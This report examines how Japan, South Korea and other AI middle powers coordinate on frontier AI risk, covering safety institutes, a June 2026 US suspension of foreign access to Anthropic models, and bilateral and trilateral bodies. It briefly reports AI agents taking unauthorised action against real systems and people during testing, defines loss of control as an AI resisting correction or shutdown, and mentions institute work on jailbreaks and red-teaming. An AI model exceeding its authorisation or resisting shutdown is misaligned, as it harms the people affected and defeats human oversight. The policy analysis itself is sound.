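# Standing International Coordination on Advanced AI Risk among East Asian Democracies and Other Middle Powers

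## What middle powers, advanced AI risk and standing coordination mean

Standing international coordination on advanced AI risk means permanent arrangements through which governments jointly prepare for and respond to severe harm from the most capable AI models. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have a particular interest in such coordination. All three are rich, heavily digitised democracies whose banks, ministries and manufacturers want to use these models, and attackers could use the same models against them. But companies in the United States and China build nearly all the leading models, so the three governments have little say over what a model can do, when its developer releases it, or whether it stays available. Many other states are in the same position, and writers on AI governance now call them middle powers.

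### Middle powers

"Middle power" is an older and vaguer term in international relations than in writing on AI. Scholars rank states by material and military capability, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions and how their diplomats describe them. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that scholars have never agreed which of these should decide. Writers on AI adopted the term in a narrower sense, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues instead define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the moment), but has enough weight as a market, regional influence or rule-maker to affect how companies deploy them. Without a frontier developer, it cannot regulate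 at the point where a company creates such a model. They dropped the wealth test partly because it leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions in their survey.

Position is the better criterion for thinking about coordination because it identifies the problem these states share. It also makes it possible to decide which countries belong in the group. Schwab and colleagues use the threshold in Californian law, which treats a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and apply it using published third-party estimates as of 30 July 2026. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, but both companies fall below the threshold, so both countries stay in the group. A country leaves the group once a local company completes a training run above the threshold.

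Japan is so far a middle power in AI, although it has one of the world's largest economies and is the only Asian member of the G7. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes Japan's strategy to a recognition that it cannot set de facto standards as the United States can, or drive global standardisation as the European Union does. Its officials have concentrated instead on making others' rules compatible. In June 2026 Tokyo's Sakana AI launched a model as an alternative to Anthropic's best, according to Constantin (2026), in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*. Such a launch does not settle Japan's classification, which depends on training compute and not on how a company positions its product.

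South Korea is a harder case because it builds its own models, its government runs a national project to produce a domestic foundation model (a large model on which others can build products), and its firms make much of the world's memory chips. Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, quotes Lim Jong-in of Korea University, who thinks replacing the leading global models through that project will be extremely difficult and values it mainly for nurturing local industry. Lim puts more faith in chips, arguing that no advanced model can run without them. A state that can withhold memory chips has real leverage over the people who build models, but it still cannot inspect a model before release or order changes to it, and those are the powers the definition concerns.

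Taiwan has the same kind of leverage in a stronger form, because its factories make most of the world's advanced processors. Calling it a middle power is difficult because "power" usually means a state, and most governments do not recognise Taiwan as one. Schwab and colleagues write of "jurisdictions" and count the European Union among their twenty, so their definition of an AI middle power does not require recognition. Taiwan has the dependence and the market they describe, but they also describe middle powers as participants in the multilateral processes that negotiate AI norms, and Taiwan is mostly shut out of those.

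### Frontier models and the risks governments have in mind

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about virology without separate training for each. Every product built on the model draws on the abilities it gained in training. A regulator who examines only products therefore acts late and may miss a dangerous ability, since no single product need display it. The 10^26 threshold is a proxy for ability. It measures the computation used in training, and a more efficient developer could reach the same ability with less. Distribution also affects how much control a developer keeps over a model. Some developers keep the model on their own computers and sell access, which they can cut off. Others publish the trained parameters. Anyone can then run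 this open-weight model, and its release cannot be reversed.

Advanced AI risk is the risk of severe harm from advanced AI models, through misuse or loss of human control. The biological worry is that models will give people uplift in making weapons. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with other available tools. Cyber risk is the most tangible at present. Anthropic's Mythos models find software vulnerabilities at an expert level, which helps both defenders and attackers of a power grid's software. Loss of control means that an AI resists correction or shutdown, or that an AI agent does things no one authorised. Schwab and colleagues cite disclosures of July 2026 in which the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers described agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability testing. The institute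 counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

Governments do not all worry about the same items on this list, which could cause trouble for a common body. CSIS, writing about 2025, found that the Japanese public was markedly less worried than Western publics about future AI threatening humanity, and that Japan's official strategies focused more on making national rules compatible than on reducing risks at home. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety in terms of fairness, privacy, security and transparency, which is much broader than weapons and runaway agents and has a different emphasis. Governments could probably agree most easily on cyber risk, which Japan's finance minister was discussing in terms of worst cases by the summer of 2026.

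### The national testing bodies

Each of the three has a public body that tests AI, and none of these bodies can stop a company from releasing a model.

Japan announced its AI Safety Institute in December 2023, a month after the first AI Safety Summit in Britain, and opened it in February 2024. The secretariat sits inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body for IT and its security. The institute had about 30 people in March 2026, including part-timers. By its own comparison, the American institute and the EU's AI Office had about 60 each, and the British institute about 200. Its job is to support the government with research, evaluation methods and standards, under directions from the Cabinet Office and the ministries. It has published testing guides and an open-source evaluation tool, and signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. But according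 to its status report, building an environment for third-party evaluation and then using it to study the misuse of frontier models are still future work.

The government's basic plan of December 2025 calls for roughly doubling the institute's staff at once. The institute acknowledges that AI specialists are scarce and that civil-service terms make them hard to hire. It also calls itself a "virtual organization" because its people work under the different information rules of several parent bodies. Twelve ministries and agencies and five partner organisations have a part in it, and the institute says these layers of governance make a quick response difficult. These constraints are a drawback because other governments might want to contact it in an emergency.

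South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory, with plans for about thirty staff. It evaluates models and researches risks, while the Ministry of Science and ICT retains regulatory power. Taiwan's nearest equivalent is the AI Evaluation Center, which the Ministry of Digital Affairs set up in December 2023. It is more like a product-testing service than a safety institute on the British model. Developers voluntarily submit language models and other AI products, and the center checks them against criteria such as accuracy, fairness and security. Japan's institute lists South Korea, Malta and Kenya, but not Taiwan, among the main partners with which it exchanged views in the year to March 2026.

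### The withdrawal of June 2026

Foreign governments' efforts to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in the summer of 2026 showed what dependence means in practice. Anthropic had unveiled Mythos in April and, fearing misuse, offered it only to vetted organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, reached an agreement on Japanese access with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026) of 3 June, Bessent had promised access in two weeks and it took a little over three. On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, including the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions, according to Jiji Press's *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). In South Korea, the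 Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics gained access at about the same time.

Anthropic released two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards for the general public. About three days later, on the afternoon of 12 June, the US government used export controls to forbid any foreign national from accessing either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter that gave no details of the security concern. The company understood the government to be worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and considered the finding minor. Nam cites a different account from the news site Semafor, that the trigger was a China-linked group gaining access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains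 that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users in Taiwan therefore lost Fable 5 too, though Anthropic's other models kept running.

Governments in the region learned of the decision much as the public did. In Seoul, the science ministry contacted Anthropic to find out what had happened, and officials discussed a response under the Office of National Security, according to 서 (2026), in *美, 앤트로픽 '미토스5' 외국인 접근 제한…정부 "사실관계 파악 중"*, a report in the Korean outlet iNews24. Samsung was among the organisations cut off, which suggests that making chips does not guarantee access. Japanese minister Katayama Satsuki still had no precise official explanation four days after the order. In the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026) of 16 June, she called a possible pause in Japan's testing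 "not necessarily a major issue". She was more concerned about whether three days of worldwide release had put dangerous capability into the wrong hands, and said Japan had to plan for the worst case because Washington had not given a definite assessment.

Japan also had other suppliers. During the suspension, its three largest banks became eligible to use an advanced Google AI tool, according to *3 Japan Megabanks Eligible to Use Google's Advanced AI Tool*. This reduced the suspension's impact, but Google is also an American company, subject to the same export laws.

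Fortune (2026) reported that the US government lifted the controls on 30 June, after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as two weeks of work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, and Anthropic announced that day that access to Mythos 5 was also back. A set of US organisations had already regained Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, but the Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for its wider group of domestic and international partners. It is unclear when the Japanese and Korean partners regained access.

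The interruption is fairly weak evidence that middle powers suffer when Washington cuts access, because it was short, older models stayed up, and there is no public account of serious damage in Japan or South Korea. It is much better evidence of a gap in information. Both allied governments had organisations inside the restricted programme, but neither could find out promptly whether it faced a new danger, and they sought answers through separate channels. Tokyo, at least, seems to have drawn a lesson about reliance. By late July it was building AI dialogues with India, France and others, and the South China Morning Post's *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026) linked the effort to the American restriction.

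### Five tests of a standing body

Much cooperation is ad hoc, meaning that governments meet for a particular occasion and have no obligation to meet again. The Katayama–Bessent agreement was ad hoc, and it got Japanese banks their access. But four days after the order of 12 June, the same relationship had not produced an explanation. In this report, an arrangement is standing if it passes five tests.

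1. It has a fixed membership. Members then know in advance who must send a warning and who will receive it, and they can settle how to protect secrets before there are any to share. Katayama, with no such entitlement to invoke, suggested that Japan would be content with treatment on a "most-favored basis".
2. It has a written mandate, saying which risks it covers and what it may do about them. Friendly ministers leave office, and governments change their minds about AI safety, as several did in 2025 when they turned towards innovation. A text gives their successors something to inherit, or at least something they must openly abandon.
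3. Its meetings follow a schedule. In June 2026 Katayama expected to raise the withdrawal at a G7 summit that happened to fall five days after it. South Korea and Taiwan are not G7 members, and in another month Japan would have had no summit either. Regular meetings also let officials compare test results when nothing has gone wrong, which is most of the time.
4. It employs its own staff. Officials on loan go home and take what they have learned with them. CSIS describes this problem inside Japan's Cabinet Office, which has relied on short transfers from two ministries for its knowledge of AI. A secretariat keeps the files and the phone numbers, and does the work between meetings that no member's ministry would put first.
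5. It has a procedure for emergencies: who can call one, how fast the others must answer, and what they may pass on before the facts are certain. Scheduled meetings are no substitute. A model can spread across the world in three days.

Governments probably find the fourth test easiest to skip, because staff, unlike a communiqué, cost money every year. The fifth is the hardest to judge from outside, since a written procedure can exist for years before anyone finds out whether it works.

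None of the five concerns legal force. "Standing" and "binding" are separate properties, though people often confuse them. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the large economies, has a permanent secretariat in Basel and a full calendar of meetings, but its decisions are not legally binding. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 binds its parties not to use chemical or biological weapons in war, but it created no organisation, staff or meetings. Schwab and colleagues argue that middle powers, acting individually, are in no position to write treaties that constrain frontier developers, but could build the operational machinery around such treaties. If they are right, a body without legal force could still provide much of what Tokyo and Seoul lacked in June 2026, when a reliable answer to a factual question would have been more useful to them than a treaty right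 to complain.

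## Regular talks and secretariats in Northeast Asia

The foreign ministries of Japan and South Korea opened a channel for talks on AI in February 2026. In June, the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. There is no public sign that either government used the channel during the suspension, and its next session was in late October, more than four months after the US order. Japan and South Korea also belong to two trilateral bodies with "secretariat" in their names, one with the United States and the other with China.

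Northeast Asia has many regular intergovernmental consultations but only one office with staff dedicated to joint work, and the published descriptions of that office's work do not mention AI risk. Officials who take part in consultations return afterward to jobs in which the partner country is one item among many, while the office's staff work only on joint business, even in months when no minister is thinking about it. The two arrangements are easy to confuse, partly because governments announce them in similar language.

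### The Japan–South Korea talks on AI

The talks go back to a summit in Busan on 30 September 2025, where Ishiba Shigeru, then Japan's prime minister, and South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, agreed to convene a joint committee on science and technology. AI was among its subjects, according to *Japan-ROK Summit Meeting (Summary)* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2025). The committee is based on an agreement of December 1985 but had not met since October 2009.

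Japan and South Korea resumed their science and technology cooperation meetings in Tokyo on 27 November 2025, after a gap of 16 years. Han Min-young, a director general at Seoul's foreign ministry, led a delegation that included the science and trade ministries. The two sides discussed AI alongside quantum technology, space and biotechnology, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, Japan hold 1st science, tech cooperation meeting in 16 years* (2025). Seoul is to host the next session. In the South Korean wording quoted in MLex's *South Korea, Japan resume science-technology meeting to discuss AI, quantum* (2025), the two governments promised to "work toward" regular sessions, a weak promise that they could keep without ever setting a date.

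South Korea and Japan then held their first foreign ministry talks devoted to AI on 5 February 2026. Shin Dong-min, head of the AI diplomacy division in South Korea's ministry, met Akira Kadomoto, head of the economic diplomacy strategy division in Japan's. They compared national AI policies and discussed cooperation in the UN, the OECD, the G7 and other forums, according to *The First ROK-Japan Foreign Ministries' AI Working Level Meeting Held* (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The only field the ministry names for practical cooperation is "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, and it does not mention frontier models in its summary. The two sides agreed to hold such meetings regularly.

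The second session took place in Seoul on 21 October 2026, with many more ministries in the room. 春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓、AI協議の2回目をソウルで開催 総務・経産・文科などの関係者も出席*, an article in a Japanese online newspaper, sets out the Japanese foreign ministry's account. Japan sent officials from the foreign ministry, the communications, industry and education ministries, and the Cabinet Office. South Korea sent its foreign, science, industry and culture ministries and its national AI strategy committee. The agenda had four items:

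- what each country is doing to build safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- how to respond to frontier AI
- governance, including safety and security, with the Hiroshima AI Process (a G7 initiative on AI rules) as the main example
- cooperation with third countries, including those of the Global South

Frontier AI now had its own item. The events of the summer are the obvious explanation, though the Japanese account gives no reason. The longer list of participants may matter more, because foreign ministries do not test models or protect power grids. A channel confined to them could have relayed questions but answered few. Even so, neither published list names a safety institute or a cybersecurity agency, though both lists are open-ended and such officials may have attended.

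The two sides agreed to keep in close contact and to continue meeting regularly. They had also agreed in February to meet regularly. The Japanese ministry announced no joint statement, signed document, or joint project, and no date or place for a third session. Most diplomatic channels produce little in their first year, and this one did hold its second session within nine months, in the other capital. But nothing published would oblige Tokyo and Seoul to tell each other about a dangerous model.

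The participants' rank also limits these talks, which are between heads of divisions. A division head can exchange information but probably cannot commit a government to hand over a confidential test result. By contrast, a senior deputy foreign minister chairs Japan's equivalent talks with France, and companies from both countries joined the first session in Paris in June 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI* (2026).

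AI also comes up, or could come up, in several other Japan–South Korea meetings. The vice-ministers responsible for communications and digital technology met for 75 minutes in Seoul on 27 February 2026 for the second Japan-Korea ICT Policy Forum, according to *Results of the Second Japan-Korea ICT Policy Forum* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. An economic security dialogue in Tokyo on 1 September had advanced technology on its agenda, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, Japan hold economic security dialogue to discuss nurturing advanced tech* (2026). Separate channels let specialists talk to their counterparts, but in an emergency an official in Seoul would not know which one to use, because no published document makes any of them responsible for urgent news about a model.

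### Contact between the safety institutes and the defence ministries

The Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes, which test models, held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, after the two countries' diplomats had met. Thirty researchers and engineers took part. According to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026), the Japanese institute's international work had until then centred on British and American counterparts and on American developers. It had signed a memorandum with OpenAI in May and already had one with Anthropic.

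On the first day, the South Korean institute presented its policy research and its evaluations of models and systems, and the Japanese institute presented trials of safety evaluation in business settings such as health care and robotics. In the more technical sessions on the second day, the Japanese side described JAI-Trust, a project to build benchmarks for the safety and security of generative AI in Japan. Eight groups are working on it, covering bias, the risks of conversing with AI, false information, field-specific problems, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), information leaks, agents, and security. The South Koreans described their red-teaming of multimodal models, in which testers simulate attacks on models that handle images or sound as well as text.

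Both institutes have a good reason to work together on language. Safeguards that hold up in English can fail in Japanese or Korean, and an American developer has less incentive than the Japanese and Korean governments to find out how. Jailbreaks, agents and security also bear directly on advanced AI risk. The rest of the programme mostly concerned whether ordinary AI products are reliable and fair, and the published account does not mention biological weapons. The institutes said they wanted to lay a basis for continuing to exchange information, but they announced no agreement to share test results, no joint test and no second workshop. The Japanese foreign ministry's report on the diplomats' session twelve days later did not connect it to the workshop.

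The defence ministries have also put AI on their agenda, but for military use. In January 2026 the two ministers, Koizumi Shinjiro and Ahn Gyu-back, agreed to work together on bringing AI and unmanned weapons into their forces, according to a Reuters report carried by Chronicle.lu (2026). They met again in Seoul on 28 June, a little over two weeks after the American order. *Korea, Japan defense chiefs agree to cooperate on AI* (Park, 2026) quotes their joint statement on "continuing discussions" about advanced technology "including AI". The reported text does not mention what hostile users might do with a frontier model, or the two countries warning each other about one.

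Park also reports a political limit that would affect any sharing of secrets. Japan wants an agreement under which Japanese and Korean forces could supply each other with fuel, food and ammunition. President Lee said in June that there was a practical need for it but that Koreans would find it emotionally difficult to accept. The safety institutes may find cooperation easier than the armed forces do, because exchanging results on a chatbot's safeguards is much less historically sensitive than letting Japanese forces use Korean supplies.

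### The partnership with the United States

On 18 August 2023 the leaders of the United States, Japan and South Korea met at Camp David and agreed to make their occasional talks more regular, with annual meetings at several levels. They also made a "commitment to consult" one another about regional challenges, provocations and threats. Kanodia (2025), in *Securing the future of US–Japan–South Korea cooperation*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, counts at least 80 meetings since then, through more than 20 channels. At Camp David the leaders also pledged money for joint research in fields including AI, and after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 the three governments agreed to promote AI rules that emphasise safety, trust, innovation and inclusivity.

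Two of Kanodia's findings are especially relevant to an AI emergency. The three countries built a system that shares data on North Korean missile launches in real time through an American military headquarters in Hawaii, and it has worked since January 2024. They also tried to set up a crisis hotline between their foreign ministries or national security agencies, but failed because of bureaucratic delay and a lack of money. Kanodia's source for the failure is an interview, so the details are hard to check. A line between the defence ministries does exist. The three governments can therefore pass on urgent information quickly when they have agreed beforehand what to share. Sensors can detect a missile launch, but for AI, somebody would first have to define which events to report.

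Officials from Japan, South Korea and the United States first raised the idea of a joint secretariat in May 2024. In September, with a change of leader expected in two of the three countries, their foreign ministers set a year-end deadline (CSIS, *The Legacy of Camp David*, 2024). The leaders created the secretariat at a summit in Lima on 15 November, making it "responsible for coordinating and implementing our shared commitments" (The Japan Times, 2024). Their statement listed AI safety as an area of cooperation, along with defence, critical minerals and development aid (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, *Japan, South Korea, U.S. Cement Wide-ranging Partnership*). The secretariat first met in Seoul five days later. Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., S. Korea Hold 1st Joint Secretariat Meeting* (2024) attributes the hurry to the approaching inauguration of Donald Trump, who has little interest in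 multilateral arrangements.

The secretariat could start work in five days only because it had nobody to hire. A deputy assistant secretary from the State Department and two deputy directors-general from the Asian foreign ministries attended that first meeting, and all three had other jobs. Officials with other jobs have continued to run it since. *ROK-U.S.-Japan Trilateral Coordinating Secretariat Managing Board Meeting (January 29)* (2026), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes a "managing board" of three foreign ministry officials, who reviewed progress on security, the economy, advanced technology and exchanges between their peoples. The three governments' announcements mention no separate staff, office or budget. Junior officials presumably prepare the papers and follow up, but they work for their own ministries.

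The secretariat does consult regularly, though. Its board met in Seoul in January 2026, in Tokyo in June and in Washington in August. The Tokyo meeting was on 12 June, and later that day, after it had ended, the US government issued its order against foreign access to Anthropic's models. The State Department's representative in Tokyo may well not have known about the order, since the Commerce Department handles export controls. Officials at the meeting reviewed cooperation on security, the economy and technology, according to a UPI report in the Miami Herald (2026). The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' notice of the meeting, *Japan-U.S.-ROK Trilateral Coordinating Secretariat Meeting* (2026), does not mention AI. Neither does the notice of the Washington meeting, which took place on 24 August, almost eight weeks after the controls ended.

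Foreign ministers set the agenda above this level, and they met often in 2026. In Manila on 22 July they talked for about 35 minutes about advanced technology, North Korea's cyber operations and a joint early-warning system for supply chains, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Prokerala's *US, Japan, South Korea boost tech ties* (2026) reports that in New York in September they named AI, quantum technology, digital infrastructure and biotechnology as priority areas, announced a new consultation on economic security and backed closer links between their national laboratories. The article reports nothing on AI safety. The leaders had listed AI safety as a field of cooperation in 2024, but by 2026 the ministers were treating AI mainly as a technology to develop and supply.

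The links between national laboratories could still become useful, because the laboratories employ people who understand both weapons and computing. The partnership's bigger difficulty is that one member controls access to the models. In June 2026 Tokyo and Seoul wanted information from Washington about a decision it had made. The commitment to consult about regional threats was not written for that case, and neither ally can enforce it.

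### The secretariat in Seoul

China, Japan and South Korea have the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat, an international organisation with its own office, budget and staff. The partnership with the United States has no such organisation. South Korea's president proposed the secretariat in October 2009, the three governments signed a founding agreement in December 2010, and it opened in Seoul in September 2011, almost two years after the proposal.

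The secretariat shared by Japan, China and South Korea had 35 staff in January 2025, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *日中韓協力事務局 (Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat)* (2025). A secretary-general and two deputies, one from each country, run it, with four department heads under them. It recruits the other 28, who are general staff, openly from the three countries. The post of secretary-general rotates among the countries every two years. The budget is about $3.7 million a year, which the members share equally. That is cheap for a small permanent office, but a body that tested frontier models would need far more money for computing time and specialists.

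The secretariat supports summits and ministerial meetings, looks for joint projects and tries to make three-way cooperation better known. The ministry's list of the secretariat's activities includes an annual forum, a youth summit, a speech contest and exchanges of journalists, but nothing about AI. The list is nearly two years old and may leave out smaller projects, but it gives no indication that the secretariat has the technical staff or secure communications that work on AI risk would need.

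The three governments could give the secretariat part of that work. China is home to developers of leading models, so a permanent channel to Beijing about those models would be valuable, especially for open-weight ones. Japan and South Korea could use the secretariat to ask China questions and perhaps to agree on general principles, but they would need somewhere else to share what they know about their own vulnerabilities, such as an unpatched weakness in Japan's power grid.

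### Pax Silica and the security of supply

Japan and South Korea also belong to Pax Silica, a group that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI. Its members signed a declaration on cooperation across that chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in the following months. Taiwan took part in the launch without signing, then endorsed the declaration in a separate statement with the United States.

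The State Department counts frontier models among the layers of the supply chain that Pax Silica members should secure, but securing access to a model does not address the risk from what it could do, such as help someone design a pathogen. Governments guard against shortages of chemicals or memory chips, or loss of access to a model, with stockpiles, extra suppliers and early notice of export restrictions, and trade ministries and companies hold most of the relevant information. Managing the risk from a model requires test results, reports of misuse, and people who can judge whether a safeguard works.

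The two aims partly overlap. The June withdrawal was both a safety scare and a supply disruption, and a good early-warning system for supply chains might have given Tokyo and Seoul some notice of it. Chip controls also affect who can train a dangerous model, which is part of the American case for them. But the aims can also conflict. A group that exists to build AI infrastructure faster has little reason to delay a model's release while someone checks it. And a warning that a model will soon be unavailable would not have told Japan's finance minister whether people who might misuse it already had access, which was her concern in June.

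### How the arrangements fare on the five tests

None of these arrangements passes all five tests of a standing body. The table has a separate column for work on advanced AI risk because a permanent body may do no work on AI.

| Arrangement | Fixed membership | Written mandate | Scheduled meetings | Own staff | Emergency procedure | Work on advanced AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan–South Korea AI talks | Yes | None published | Agreed in principle; two held, no date for a third | No | None announced | Frontier AI on the agenda in October 2026 |
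| Workshop of the two AI safety institutes | Yes | None published | One held | Staff of the two institutes | None announced | Some: jailbreaks, agents, security |
| US–Japan–South Korea secretariat | Yes | Yes, in the leaders' statement of 2024 | Three meetings in 2026 | None announced | A general commitment to consult; the diplomatic hotline failed | None reported |
| China–Japan–South Korea secretariat | Yes | Yes, a founding agreement | The office is permanent; summits are irregular | Yes, 35 in 2025 | None listed | None listed |
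| Pax Silica | Signatories known, but still growing | A general declaration | At US initiative | Run from the State Department | None known | Supply, not model risk |

The two secretariats do best on the first four tests, and each includes a country with frontier developers. The Japan–South Korea talks are the only diplomatic arrangement here made up entirely of middle powers, and they have the least structure. They are also the only one whose recent agenda included frontier models as a separate subject. Taiwan belongs to neither secretariat and takes no part in the bilateral talks. Its only link to the arrangements in the table is through Pax Silica.

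### What survives a political quarrel

Japan and South Korea have serious disputes from time to time, and any joint work on AI would have to survive the next one. The worst recent dispute began in October 2018, when South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans whom it had forced to work during the Second World War. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals that makers of chips and displays need. It then took South Korea off its list of trusted trading partners, and South Korea retaliated in kind. South Korea also announced it would leave a 2016 agreement on sharing military intelligence, but suspended that decision in November 2019 after heavy American pressure, hours before the agreement was due to lapse. Japan reversed its trade measures only in 2023.

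*한-미-일 삼자 협력의 제도화* (Govella, 2024) describes how three-way cooperation with the United States had effectively stalled by early 2022 because of tension between Tokyo and Seoul over history, law, trade and territory. Washington's involvement did not prevent this. The Seoul secretariat that the two countries share with China kept its staff and files and continued to operate. A Japanese diplomat took over as its head on schedule on 1 September 2019, in the middle of the dispute, and its annual forum took place that year. But the secretariat could not make the three governments meet, and their leaders held no summit between December 2019 and May 2024, partly because of the pandemic.

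The intelligence agreement also survived, and it may be the better model for AI. Its legal text included a notice period, so leaving took a public decision and several months, during which others could object. A consultation can end without any such decision if officials don't arrange the next one. The agreement also produced something that military staffs used.

Talks between Japan and South Korea have lapsed repeatedly, and not only because of quarrels. Their science and technology committee did not meet between 2009 and 2025, even though it was backed by a treaty. The gap began ten years before the export dispute, so that dispute cannot explain its start, although arguments over territory and wartime history ran through much of the period. Consultations on counter-terrorism began in 2002, reached their seventh round in 2016, and resumed only in May 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of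 Foreign Affairs (2026). According to Adnkronos' *Japan, S. Korea Hold Security Talks in Seoul* (2026), the two countries' security talks began in 1998 and had their fourteenth meeting in May 2026. That is an average of one meeting every two years. Neglect seems to endanger such channels at least as much as hostility does, and the AI talks have the same design.

A lapse in regular talks can also make a dispute worse. When Japan tightened export controls on South Korea in 2019, one reason its trade ministry gave was that the two countries had not held their regular export control talks for about three years. South Koreans widely saw this as a pretext, and it may have been, but Japan could not have used it if the talks had continued.

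The present arrangements have so far survived changes of leadership. All three leaders who met at Camp David had left office by August 2026 (Korea Economic Institute of America, 2026). In December 2025, Kanodia argued that the most realistic future for the partnership was for officials to keep working with little high-level support. Officials did keep meeting in 2026, and foreign ministers took more interest than that forecast implied. The Seoul secretariat also got its next Japanese head on 1 September 2026, despite a bitter dispute between Beijing and Tokyo over Taiwan that had begun in November 2025. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Appointment of Mr. NISHIOKA Tatsushi, Minister at the Embassy of Japan* (2026) records that the outgoing South Korean head had served three years instead of the normal two, but does not explain why.

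Japan and South Korea have had only minor friction since the Busan summit. In November 2025 Japan refused to refuel South Korea's military aerobatic team because the team had trained near Dokdo, a group of islets that both countries claim. The science committee still met in Tokyo that month. This is mildly encouraging, but the refusal was a much smaller matter than the export controls of 2019.

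## Wider groups that Japan and South Korea take part in

Japan and South Korea also work on AI risk in much larger groups, with members as far apart as Canada and Kenya. These arrangements take four forms. In a network of institutes, technical staff compare methods and results with their counterparts abroad, mostly without ministers' involvement. A club of governments chooses its own members and meets in private, so its discussions can be frank, but outsiders hear about them afterwards, if at all. In a voluntary reporting scheme, many companies answer the same questions, and the scheme relies on publication to keep their answers honest. Any leader may sign an open declaration, but it creates no organisation unless the signatories later set one up.

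Leaders pressed for more formal arrangements in the autumn of 2026, after the July disclosures about unauthorised action by AI agents. Japan took part in most of the resulting meetings, and South Korea took part in fewer.

### The International Network

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU backed cooperation between their AI safety institutes. The institutes first met as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. South Korea's institute formally opened the week after the meeting.

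The members agreed to research the risks of advanced AI, develop common testing practices and guidance on interpreting test results, and help countries with less technical capacity. They have since tested models together several times. They have published no voting rule, and cooperation is voluntary, so no member can make another run a test or share a result. This is a reasonable way for small public bodies to do joint research, but each institute answers to its own government, and an agreement among testers does not commit any government to act on the findings.

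The United States chaired the network at first. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The American institute had already become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one had replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. Dropping "safety" from the network's name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in. The change had little effect on the scientists' work, which was mostly measurement.

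The American center is part of the Commerce Department, so when the export order came in June 2026, the Japanese and South Korean institutes already had a working relationship with an office in the department responsible for it. But they had built that relationship to compare test methods. The network's founding statement does not require members to warn each other, and the institutes may have known no more than their ministers did.

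The network's usefulness also depends on what each member can test at home. In remarks on 10 July 2026, published by her office, Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, promised to strengthen the country's institute. She also promised to review Japan's AI law so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI itself. If that happens, Japan will have more findings of its own to share.

### The G7

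The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The group has no treaty, headquarters or permanent staff. One member holds the presidency each calendar year, hosts the leaders' summit and runs the working groups. The next president takes over the ongoing work but can drop any subject.

France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June. On the last day they discussed AI for about 110 minutes over lunch with the chief executives of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Japan's Sakana AI. According to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026), Takaichi called for attention to the serious risks of frontier AI as well as its opportunities. She named finance, telecommunications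 and electricity as sectors where cybersecurity mattered. She also promoted Japanese investment in AI for robots and specialised industries.

Japan's prime minister and Anthropic's chief executive attended the lunch while the American order was still in force. In its account, the ministry does not mention the order or any arrangement for "trusted partners" to keep their access to American models. The account covers mainly Takaichi's remarks, so others may have raised both subjects.

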